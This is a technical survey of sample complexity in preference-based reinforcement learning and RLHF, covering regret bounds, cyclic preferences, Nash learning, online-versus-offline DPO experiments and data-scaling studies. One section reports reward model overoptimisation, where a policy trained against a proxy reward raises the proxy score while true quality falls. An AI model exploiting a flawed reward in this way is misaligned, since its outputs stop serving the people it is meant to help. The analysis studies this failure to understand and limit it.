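*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) does not use repeated labels. Each round, the learner draws a reward at random from around the current estimate, trains a policy for it, and compares one trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous policy. For a linear reward with d features, the regret is of order √(d³T/γ), up to logarithmic factors. A second version collects trajectories in batches and picks the most informative pairs, so that labellers can work in parallel. Both versions assume a solver that can nearly optimise any reward in the environment, and T excludes the interactions this solver uses.

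### How the bound grows with the number of steps

Mao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, count everything in one regret bound. They introduce the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, a relative of the eluder dimension that accounts both for feedback arriving once per trajectory and for its being a comparison. In a linear MDP, where rewards and the distribution of the next state are linear in d known features, this dimension is of order dH. The regret is then at most of order

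dH · √T · max(H^(3/2), 1/κ),

up to logarithms, where κ is a constant that depends on the problem. In bounds of this kind it is usually the slope γ.

If κ is that slope and the total reward stays between 0 and 1, 1/κ is about 5.1, and H^(3/2) exceeds it from three steps onwards. The regret then grows as H^(5/2), and the number of comparisons needed for a given ε grows as d²H⁵/ε². Doubling the length of a dialogue then multiplies the comparisons by 32, and a ten-turn dialogue needs about 3,900 times as many as a single turn. If each step can instead add up to 1 to the total reward, 1/κ grows like e^H and exceeds H^(3/2) at every length.

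Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences isn't fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards. This is true of the dependence on T, but their bound is near-optimal only up to factors in H and κ, and those factors account for most of the bound's size when tasks are long.

The bound for multi-turn RLHF therefore depends on what counts as a step. Treating each of 1,000 tokens as a step would put a factor of 10^15 into the bound. H stays small if each message is a step, but then a linear function of the features has to predict how a user will respond to any message, which is difficult.

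### Several imperfect sources

Developers often mix labels from contractors, experts and AI models. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. In each of K episodes, M sources all label the same pair of trajectories, one from the learner and one from the reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's trajectory can differ from an ideal labeller's by a total of at most ω over the K episodes.

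When the dynamics are known, Shi and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order √(K/M) + ω, measured in win rate against the reference policy and ignoring dimensions and logarithms. With K = 10,000 episodes, M = 4 sources and ω = 20, this is 70. A learner that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased can have regret of order ω√K, here 2,000. The bias distorts its estimate, so its confidence set may exclude the truth, and because it chooses policies optimistically, it keeps repeating the mistake. Shi and colleagues avoid this by giving less weight to comparisons on which the plausible rewards still disagree, since a biased label would do the most damage there.

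No algorithm can remove the ω term. Suppose one of two actions beats the reference with probability 50% + ω/K and the other with probability 50%, while every source labels at random. All the sources stay within the budget, but the learner cannot tell from their labels which action is better, so it loses about ω/2 in total.

Extra sources help less than √(K/M) suggests, because each one adds a label to every episode. Without bias, 10,000 episodes with 4 labels each give an average shortfall of 0.005, the same as 40,000 episodes with 1 label each, so extra sources reduce the number of interactions needed but not the number of labels. When the dynamics are unknown, the regret has a further term that doesn't shrink with M, since more labels on the same trajectories give no new information about how users reply.

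The budget is also a demanding assumption, because it must hold for whatever policies the learner runs, including one that keeps producing the same kind of trajectory. A source that overrates long answers by 5 percentage points therefore requires ω = 0.05K, which makes the regret bound linear in K. Most biases are probably small and stable, and for these the theorem guarantees only that the damage stays proportional to the bias.

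### A cycle of three responses

A group can have circular preferences even if each member is consistent. Suppose 40% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, 20% rank them B, C, A, and 40% rank them C, A, B. A random labeller then prefers A to B with probability 80%, B to C with 60%, and C to A with 60%.

If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. Under these rewards, A should beat C 57% of the time and C should beat B 57% of the time, but the true figure is 40% for both. The fitted rewards therefore put two of the three pairs in the wrong order, even with unlimited labels. A policy that maximises the fitted reward always answers A and loses to C 60% of the time.

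Each response loses to one of the others more than half the time, but a policy that gives A and B 20% of the time each and C 60% of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against each of the three. This policy is called a von Neumann winner. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. When both players use it, neither can do better by switching alone. A von Neumann winner exists for any set of preferences.

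### The regularised game

Munos and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, and Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, add the usual penalty for both players:

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ beats π₂) − β · KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π₂ ‖ π₀).

The first player maximises this and the second minimises it. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique, and both players use the same policy π\*. Against a fixed opponent, the game is the earlier KL-regularised problem with the win rate as the reward, so the equilibrium satisfies

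π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(P(y beats π\*)/β).

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often, but not always the best one. In the example, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, π\* gives A, B and C with probabilities 39%, 17% and 44%. At β = 0.01, the probabilities are 22%, 18% and 60%, close to the von Neumann winner. Here β is measured in units of win probability, so its values are not comparable with those in the Bradley–Terry bounds.

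Regret has to be redefined here because there is no best reward to compare a policy against. The shortfall of a policy π is ½ minus the lowest value of J(π, π′) over all opponents π′, and regret is the sum of these shortfalls over the rounds. Ignoring the penalty, always answering A has a shortfall of 0.1 because C beats it 60% of the time. Online analyses usually count only the main policy's shortfall, as Xiong and colleagues do for rewards.

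Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward, even when the preferences are known exactly. Without a penalty, a learner that always trains to beat its latest version moves from A to C, then to B, then back to A. Munos and colleagues prove that their algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids such loops by training against a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. After T updates, the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is of order 1/T. T counts updates made with a known preference model, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, so the result does not bound the number of labels needed to learn that model.

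On a fixed dataset, Ye and colleagues' pessimistic learner has a shortfall of at most about 4·√(2·log(N/δ)·C/n), where N is the number of candidate preference functions, δ is the allowed failure probability, C is a coverage coefficient and n is the number of comparisons. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and C = 10, about 540,000 comparisons bring this bound down to 0.1.

C is harder to keep small than its counterpart for rewards, because the data must cover the equilibrium policy against every possible opponent. Under Bradley–Terry, comparing response 1 with response 2 and response 2 with response 3 also determines how 1 fares against 3, which isn't true of general preferences. A thousand responses have 999 independent reward gaps but 499,500 pairs. Ye and colleagues doubt that C is small for language models, because they measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned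 models of the same family.

### Bilinear preferences

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( φ(x, y₁)ᵀ Θ φ(x, y₂) ),

where φ lists d known features of a response and Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. That condition makes every response tie with itself. Two features are enough for a cycle: if the feature vectors of A, B and C point in three evenly spaced directions, each response beats the next with the same probability. A linear Bradley–Terry reward also fits this form, once the features include a constant.

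The main theorem shows that the shortfall is at most proportional to the squared error in the estimate of Θ. If both players use the same policy, errors in the estimated preferences cancel, because overrating y₁ against y₂ means underrating y₂ against y₁ by the same amount. An opponent can exploit the errors only by moving away from the learner's policy, which the penalty discourages. The shortfall is therefore roughly the product of two small quantities, the estimation error and the distance the opponent moves. The proof works for any strongly convex penalty, including KL.

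For regret, Lee and colleagues add a coverage assumption. The learner must have an exploration policy whose responses vary in every feature direction, with a mean squared size of at least C_min in each. In every round, one response comes from the equilibrium for the current estimate and the other from this exploration policy. The regret is at most of order

min{ d⁴ · (log T)² / (βγC_min), d² · √T · log T / √(γC_min) }.

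Greedy sampling also has a logarithmic bound for general preferences without the coverage assumption, but according to Lee and colleagues, that bound contains a factor of e^(9/β). The coverage assumption replaces this factor with 1/C_min, which is at least d when feature vectors have length at most 1.

The remaining factors are large. With 5 features, the best possible C_min, β = 0.1, γ = 0.2 and all constants set to 1, the logarithmic bound drops below 1 per round only after about 40 million rounds. With the 4,096 features of Llama 7B, d⁵ alone is about 10^18. A second algorithm explores first and then commits to one policy. Its regret bound has the rank of Θ in place of an explicit d, but still depends on d through the factor 1/C_min², which is at least d².

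Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling from several models or at several temperatures could provide the coverage. This plausibly adds variety in general, but the theorem requires it in every direction of the feature space.

### Self-play training

These games describe self-play preference training, in which the current model generates several responses to a prompt, a judge compares them, and training favours the ones that win more often. One such method, INPO, fits the next policy to the comparisons without a separate preference model.

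Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that INPO can have the same kind of delay as online DPO. In their example, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall stays above a constant while the total number of samples is below about δ·e^(1/(4β))/4. At δ = 0.5, this bound is about 18 samples for β = 0.05 and about 33,500 for β = 0.02.

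Their remedy, ENPO, adds a term that keeps each policy near the last one and a second policy that generates responses on which the comparisons so far leave the most disagreement. The regret is then of order √T, with no factor exponential in 1/β. But round t uses on the order of t³ labels, so T rounds use about T⁴/4. Ignoring all other factors, ε = 0.1 takes 100 rounds and 25 million labels, and ε = 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds and 2.5 × 10^15 labels. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the batch size. A variant, BENPO, has regret of order d·log(NT)/β, the same form as the optimistic bound for rewards, except that d now measures the complexity of the preference functions. It requires an oracle that computes equilibria exactly, which nobody has for text.

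Circular preferences can also occur in multi-step tasks, for instance when labellers compare the final results of two agents. For preferences that depend only on the final state, Wang and colleagues have two copies of a reinforcement learning algorithm play against each other. With few states and actions, this takes on the order of |S|²·|A|·H³/ε² episodes, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Every episode needs a label, so there is no saving in human queries. For linear problems with any number of states, their best rate is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, so doubling the number of steps H multiplies the number of labels by about 16,000.

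## Experiments with algorithms that carry guarantees

The theorems so far rest on assumptions that no language model meets exactly, and most have constants too loose to predict how an algorithm will perform. Experiments provide some evidence of that performance. In small simulations, researchers choose the true reward, so they can measure regret exactly. In language-model experiments, another model usually supplies the labels, and researchers compare win rates after a few rounds of training.

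### Simulations with a known reward

In the main simulation of *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, a prompt x is a list of five random numbers between 0 and 1, and each of the six possible responses is also a list of five numbers. The reward of a response a is xᵀWa, where W holds 25 weights that the learner estimates from Bradley–Terry labels. The simulation compared greedy sampling at β = 1 with an optimistic learner whose exploration bonus had a multiplier of 0.3 or 0.5. Averaged over five repetitions, the regret curves had much the same shape, and greedy sampling ended with slightly more regret.

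The paper treats these curves as support for its logarithmic bound, but it does not fit a growth rate to them. Two curves can look alike while both grow like √T, so the simulation tests only how the methods rank. The simulation also doesn't meet the theorem's assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the weights and features are uniform between 0 and 1, as the paper describes, the average reward is about 3. A second simulation, with general preferences, gave similar results, but the optimistic method used for comparison was an approximation because the exact version was too hard to compute.

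The theory also predicts that greedy sampling will have lower regret than an optimistic learner at large β and higher regret at small β. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* tests this in a simulation with three prompts, three responses, five candidate reward functions and ten values of β from 2 down to 0.0005. The learners ran for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds and saw numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at large and moderate β, and the optimistic learner had lower regret at small β.

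The predicted reversal therefore occurs, but probably not at the value of β that the bounds predict. With nine combinations of prompt and response, the eluder dimension is at most about 70. Ignoring constants, the greedy bound is then smaller only when β is above about 1, which covers two of the ten tested values. Since greedy sampling also did well at moderate β, its bound is probably too pessimistic there. The two simulations also gave different results at β = 1, where optimism did slightly better than greedy sampling in the first and much worse in the second. They differ in the problem, the feedback and the bonus, so β alone doesn't determine which method does better.

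*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* reuses the problem with six responses but measures temperature-zero regret, which scores only the top-ranked response. In 50 online runs at each of three values of β (1, 1/2 and 1/3), the regret per round fell almost to zero well before round 100, and cumulative regret levelled off. An online DPO version produced indistinguishable curves, which is expected when both methods can reach the same policies and solve each update accurately.

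The offline part does test how regret falls as the number of comparisons, n, grows. It uses 200 simulated datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons, with responses drawn uniformly from the six. On a log scale, an exponential curve A·e^(−cn) fitted the average regret with an R² of 0.875, against 0.656 for A/n. This is weaker evidence for exponential decay than it seems, because the exponential curve has two adjustable constants and A/n has only one. A power law with a free exponent would have been a fairer alternative.

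The problem was also favourable, because the program drew random problems until it found one in which the best response's reward exceeded the runner-up's by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. The 47th problem qualified, with a smallest gap of 0.27 and an average gap of 1.9. At a gap of 1.9, the best response beats the runner-up 87% of the time. The decline over the first 1,000 comparisons could look quite different if some prompts had near-ties.

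The theorem doesn't strictly apply here either, because it requires a clear winner under every candidate reward, and all responses tie under the candidate W = 0. The fast decline fits better with Chen and Tan's result for RL-LOW, which requires a clear winner only under the true reward.

### Why fresh samples help

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, is the classic controlled study for language models. The offline learner trained directly on a set of labelled pairs, while the online learner used the same pairs to train a preference model, which labelled the learner's new samples. A separate model judged the results in place of people. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally won more often.

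Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations for the gap one at a time. The gap remained when the offline learner trained on data from an online run, when the dataset contained better responses, and when the policy was larger. The offline policies were better at telling which of two given responses was preferred, but worse at generating good responses.

Data coverage therefore can't fully explain the gap. A learner that exactly minimises its loss over all its data gets the same result whatever order the data arrive in, so an offline learner given the online data should learn the same policy. The rest of the gap has to come from something the theorems leave out, such as incomplete optimisation, or from probability moving to responses that the DPO loss does not control. Song and colleagues' later results with HyPO point to the second, because HyPO improved on DPO without any new labels.

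Kim and colleagues later ran a cleaner version of the comparison on TL;DR, a dataset of online posts to summarise. They trained a Pythia model with about a billion parameters at β = 0.1 and used a larger Pythia reward model to label the pairs. The on-policy models went through five rounds of DPO on fresh samples, while the offline models made five passes over the first round's pairs. GPT-5 mini judged the summaries against those of the SFT model. Over five runs, reported with standard deviations, the on-policy models improved substantially, while the offline models stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass.

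When Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarisation with fixed data, they found a similar decline for DPO. Its win rate fell sharply with more passes over the data, while χPO's fell less, as one would hope given χPO's stronger penalty.

Kim and colleagues' second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and the ArmoRM reward model. The next table gives win rates, corrected for answer length, against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. The starting model scored 32.0%. Preference distillation replaces the winner label in each pair with the reward model's estimated chance of winning. REBEL fits differences in reward directly and resets the reference policy every round. Its calibrated version also subtracts part of the reward that earlier rounds already built in.

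| Method | Several passes over fixed data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| Calibrated REBEL | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

This table has no error bars. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 45% has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points from the choice of prompts alone. The advantage of fresh samples is probably real, because it appears in every comparison and is 4.2 points for DPO and larger for the other two methods. REBEL's late decline of only 0.9 points is consistent with the prediction that repeated resets push the policy too far, but it could easily be chance.

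A more serious problem with both experiments is that every new round also adds labels. After five rounds on TL;DR, the on-policy learner has seen five times as many labelled pairs as the offline learner. The results show that new pairs from the current policy are better than reusing old ones, but not that they are better than the same number of pairs from the initial policy, which is the theorem's claim. Testing that claim would require giving the offline learner five different pairs per prompt from the SFT model.

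Chen and colleagues come closer to an equal comparison with a test of where the second response should come from. They ran iterative DPO on Llama-3-8B in two versions, with no exploration bonus in either. One drew both responses from the current policy, and the other drew one of them from the initial policy. After two rounds, the win rates against the initial model were almost equal, at 87.0% and 86.8%. After three rounds they were 91.2% and 89.4%, and the average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63. (The paper's table prints these two rewards the other way round, which contradicts its text and its main results.)

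The result is consistent with the earlier argument for replacing a weak opponent, which is the basis of SE-POPO. The win rate against the initial model shows little of the difference between the two policies, because both beat that model about 90% of the time. This is a single pair of runs, but it suggests that some of the benefit of on-policy sampling comes from a stronger opponent.

### What an exploration bonus adds

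Iterative DPO collects new pairs every round but does not deliberately explore, so it is the baseline needed to measure what an exploration bonus adds. Xie and colleagues found XPO more sample-efficient than versions of DPO without exploration, but called their evaluation preliminary. Two later groups tested XPO alongside their own methods.

Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO, XPO and iterative DPO over three rounds, starting from a supervised fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and used the same reward model to label response pairs and to evaluate the results on held-out prompts. Li and colleagues used a similar setup for their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), with a different reward model and a second starting model, Mistral-Instruct. GEB rewards a policy for lowering the probability of responses that the reference policy gives often. They proved that the bonus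 favours rarely sampled responses, which is a weaker guarantee than a regret bound.

The next table shows each method's win rate on held-out prompts relative to iterative DPO, in percentage points. Neither group reports error bars.

| Method | Llama (Chen and colleagues) | Llama (Li and colleagues) | Mistral (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, win rate | 72.4% | 73.1% | 78.4% |
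| XPO | +0.6 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| SELM | – | +1.1 | −0.9 |
| VPO | – | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| SE-POPO | +1.0 | – | – |
| GEB, three versions | – | +1.2 to +1.9 | +1.3 to +2.6 |

These effects are small compared with the gain from further rounds. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, plain iterative DPO rose from 62.4% after one round to 66.6% after two and 72.4% after three. The two extra rounds, with their fresh samples and new labels, added 10 points, and SE-POPO's bonus added one more.

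The differences between the bonuses may be mostly noise. XPO helped in two of three comparisons and hurt in the third. According to Li and colleagues, the practical versions of XPO and SELM use the same bonus, yet SELM beats XPO by 1.8 points on Llama and loses to it by 2.2 on Mistral. Different settings could explain some of this, but the spread is as large as most of the gains in the table.

GEB has the most consistent results, since all three versions beat DPO on both models. Choosing the best version after seeing the scores overstates the gain, and the best version differs between the models. The average gain across versions is 1.8 points on Mistral and 1.6 on Llama. The paper's text gives 0.94 for Llama, which does not match its table. On AlpacaEval, the version with the highest Llama win rate scored 24.9%, below DPO's 25.7%, while another version reached 28.3%.

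As a control, Li and colleagues included a bonus that, by their lemma, has no effect under a KL penalty. Its scores match DPO's to the last digit on both models, so the table presumably repeats the DPO run. Training DPO again with a different random seed for this control would have shown how much the scores vary by chance.

Longer answers are another possible source of the gains. Chen and colleagues point out that the bonuses in XPO and SE-POPO lower the probability of responses the learner has already sampled, which encourages longer ones. SE-POPO's AlpacaEval answers averaged 2,358 in length, against 2,257 for DPO and 1,182 for the starting model. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, SE-POPO still scored 40.1%, against 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for DPO. SE-POPO's four-point lead over DPO is better evidence for the bonus than the one-point gain on held-out prompts, although each score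 has a sampling error of nearly two points.

### When good answers are rare

Small gains on ordinary chat prompts are consistent with the theory, which predicts that exploration matters most when the initial policy seldom gives a good response. Li and colleagues tested this case with about 17,000 mathematics problems, from which they removed 5,000 that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved in at least one of two attempts. A program checked the answers, so each training pair had one right and one wrong answer. The next table gives pass@16 as a percentage.

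| Benchmark | DPO | GEB, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8 | 92.8 to 93.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8 | 64.6 to 65.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2 | 28.2 to 29.5 |

The gains of 7 to 8 points on OlympiadBench are the strongest evidence here that a bonus can help. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is about two problems. The three versions of GEB score within about one point of one another on each benchmark, unlike in the chat experiments.

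However, the filter does not select only problems whose correct answers are very rare. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time fails both attempts with probability 49%, so ordinary sampling could probably have solved many of the remaining problems easily. The experiment also does not come near the theory's hard cases, such as the earlier example of a one-in-10,000 response.

### From win rates to comparisons saved

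These experiments measure quality after a fixed number of rounds, not the number of comparisons needed to reach a given quality. Chen and colleagues give results for each round, from which the number of comparisons can be roughly estimated. SE-POPO reached 68.2% on held-out prompts after two rounds. If the rounds are equal in size and DPO improved steadily between its second and third, DPO reached the same level after about 2.3 rounds. SE-POPO would then have used about 12% fewer comparisons.

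The theory suggests a far larger saving when the reward range is large. But the bounds cover the worst problem in a broad class, and ordinary chat prompts are probably much easier. A saving of 12% is therefore compatible with the theorem, but it is no evidence that the number of comparisons grows polynomially with the reward range. Testing that would require several problems with different reward ranges.

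The experiments also use simplified versions of the algorithms in the proofs. Chen and colleagues ran SE-POPO with its simpler bonus, and report that estimating the full bonus by reweighting old responses worked very badly. Their proof covers the simpler bonus when β is small enough, but it assumes exact optimisation and a new policy after every comparison. The experiment uses three large batches. Li and colleagues apply their bonus only to rejected responses, to avoid making the preferred ones less likely. In Kim and colleagues' proof for calibrated REBEL, subtracting the built-in reward is equivalent to keeping the original reference policy only if the reward's coefficient equals β. Their experiment sets this coefficient to 0.0003, although β is 0.01 in later rounds of ordinary REBEL.

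When the same reward model labels the training data and judges the results, researchers know the reward that the learner is trying to discover, which is useful for testing theory. Chen and colleagues argue that this match is also realistic, since the same people would label the training data and use the product, and they therefore give little weight to public benchmarks. But a reward model gives the same score every time and may have flaws that people don't share, so a policy can win more often under it without giving answers that people prefer. The separate judge on AlpacaEval is a useful check, even though it is also a language model.

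A direct test of sample complexity would use the same labeller throughout, train each method at many dataset sizes with several random seeds, and record how many comparisons each method needs to reach a chosen quality. Google DeepMind's exploration study comes closer to this by measuring performance as the number of comparisons grows.

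## How measured performance grows with the number of comparisons

A learning curve plots performance against dataset size, so it is the closest empirical counterpart to a sample complexity bound. Measuring one for preference training is expensive because every point needs its own labels and training run. Most researchers therefore replace the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model, which can provide unlimited labels and also score the results. They call the reward model trained on those labels the proxy.

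### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic study of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model was InstructGPT's reward model with 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. As they optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising but the gold score peaked and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 sampled answers, but scored a description of a tornado highest among 100.

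Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward closely followed

- d·(A − B·d) for best-of-n sampling;
- d·(A − B·log d) for reinforcement learning.

A sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and B sets how soon it turns down. Best-of-n peaks at d = A/(2B), where the gain is A²/(4B). The team chose the first formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold rewards.

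An early experiment in the same study varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size predicted labels barely better than chance. Above that threshold, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula relating A and B to the amount of data. Reusing labels made almost no difference. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

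In these runs, a KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier, without raising the gold reward at a given KL divergence. This fits Huang and colleagues' argument that the KL penalty is a weak form of pessimism and that a stronger penalty, such as χPO's, is needed.

Collecting fresh labels is the other remedy. If training is split into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of B·d·log k, assuming that A and B stay the same and that d adds up over the rounds. The second round adds 0.69·B·d, the third 0.41·B·d and the fourth 0.29·B·d. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and a simulated labeller, and found the same pattern of diminishing gains. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and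 some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the labels for the latest 1,000 prompts. By the fourth round, though, the reward model trained on all the labels had four times as much data as the first one, so part of the improvement probably comes from the amount of data.

Fresh labels help less when a flawed model provides them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models with online DPO, using small AI judges as labellers and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. One 4-billion-parameter judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. The policy trained on its labels peaked at a gold rating of 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460, although every step added new comparisons. A judge of the same size that answered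 directly was less accurate on a fixed test set, yet its policy peaked at 961. Performance can therefore fall as labels accumulate, and a labeller's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of when it will.

### Which data grew

The most cited evidence that RLHF gains little from more data concerns the reinforcement learning stage, which used unlabelled prompts rather than comparisons. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) ran PPO on more than 200,000 prompts with a fixed reward model. The reward kept rising, but scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks improved quickly at first and then levelled off. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly reports that performance fell as the share of newly collected training prompts rose from 10% to 50%.

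When Hou and colleagues varied the reward model's training data instead, more data did help. They used up to 11,000 mathematics questions with 5 to 40 labelled solutions each, and best-of-64 accuracy kept rising with both. For a dataset of a given size, more questions were better than more solutions per question. (The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so they weren't comparisons either.)

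For actual comparisons, the gains are steady but small. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a rough fit for the accuracy of a reward model with P parameters after D comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015·log(D/80,000).

If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds one percentage point, about as much as making the model 4.4 times larger. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that the gain per doubling depends on the dataset. It was largest, at 2.4% to 4.7%, for a safety dataset. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data from the same source often made no difference and sometimes hurt performance.

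Accuracy can understate what a reward model has learned, because labels are noisy. If every pair had a true reward gap of 1, a perfect reward model would still predict only 73% of labels. Accuracy can also overstate what a model has learned. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, most of the reward models kept over 90% of their peak accuracy, but their predicted win probabilities moved towards 50%. A policy trained under a KL penalty depends on the size of the reward gaps, which accuracy doesn't measure.

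In the largest sweep, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs drawn from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Test loss fell as a power law on pairs in which one answer contained a planted flaw. On questions with a known right answer, only the larger models improved consistently. On people's subjective preferences, loss didn't fall with more data at any model size. When used to choose among 256 responses, the 72B model peaked at 0.6 million pairs on AlpacaEval but kept improving up to 10 million on Arena Hard, another chat benchmark. AlpacaEval tends to give long answers higher scores, while the reward model increasingly gave higher scores to shorter ones as it trained. Performance can therefore stop improving with more data because the training labels and the test reward different things.

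Performance with DPO on a fixed dataset tends to level off much sooner. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), DPO scored 80.6%, 80.9% and 80.3% on one measure of instruction following after 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that 5,000 pairs chosen for a large difference in quality did about as well as the full 16,500. For the open model *Olmo 3* (2025), scores on two benchmarks rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell. More pairs also meant more optimisation in that experiment, so the decline may come from training too long rather than from the extra labels.

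### A logarithmic limit on the gain

None of these sweeps produced a formula that links the number of comparisons to the quality of the policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a very simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, and their rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (In this subsection σ is not the logistic function.) Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. A dataset records comparisons for M pairs, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The base policy knows nothing about rewards, so it earns μ on average. For any policy that uses the labels and stays within an average KL divergence of K from the base policy, the expected gain over μ is at most

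σ · √( 2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} ).

The proof has two short halves, one for each term in the minimum.

The bound for the KL budget follows from a standard inequality. For any function f and distributions P and Q, the average of f under P is at most KL(P‖Q) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. Let f be t times the amount by which the chosen response's reward exceeds μ, for some t > 0. The base policy's choice doesn't depend on the rewards, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

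In the data, M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy therefore can't beat someone who knows the exact rewards of all the compared responses and picks the best suitable one, or takes a gain of zero if that is higher. Call that person's gain Z. The average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2), because the exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials. By Jensen's inequality, the average of Z is then at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2, and the same minimisation over t gives σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

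In the second half, the limit comes entirely from how many responses the labellers have seen, and the best of m normal draws grows only like √(2·log m). This doesn't depend on the labels being noisy, or even on their being comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a learner can get close to this limit. It picks about √(2M) responses and has labellers compare every pair, so 300,000 comparisons rank about 770 responses. It then ranks the responses by their share of wins and chooses among the suitable ones. For large M and K, the result is within a factor of √2 of the limit, with Bradley–Terry labels as well as perfect ones.

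The next table gives the limit, in units of σ, when the KL budget is large enough not to matter. The last column gives the KL divergence at which the data become the tighter limit.

| Comparisons M | Limit for p = 1 | Limit for p = 0.01 | KL at which data become the limit, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 30,000 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 300,000 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| 150 million | 6.2 | 5.5 | 14.9 |

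Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by 37% if p = 1 and by 84% if p = 0.01. Another 500-fold increase raises it by only 21% and 31%, respectively. Under the simplified law, in which the gain is proportional to √(log M), the two increases add 40% and 22%, and doubling the data from 300,000 comparisons adds less than 3%. In the table, ten times as much data justifies increasing the KL divergence by only about 2.3.

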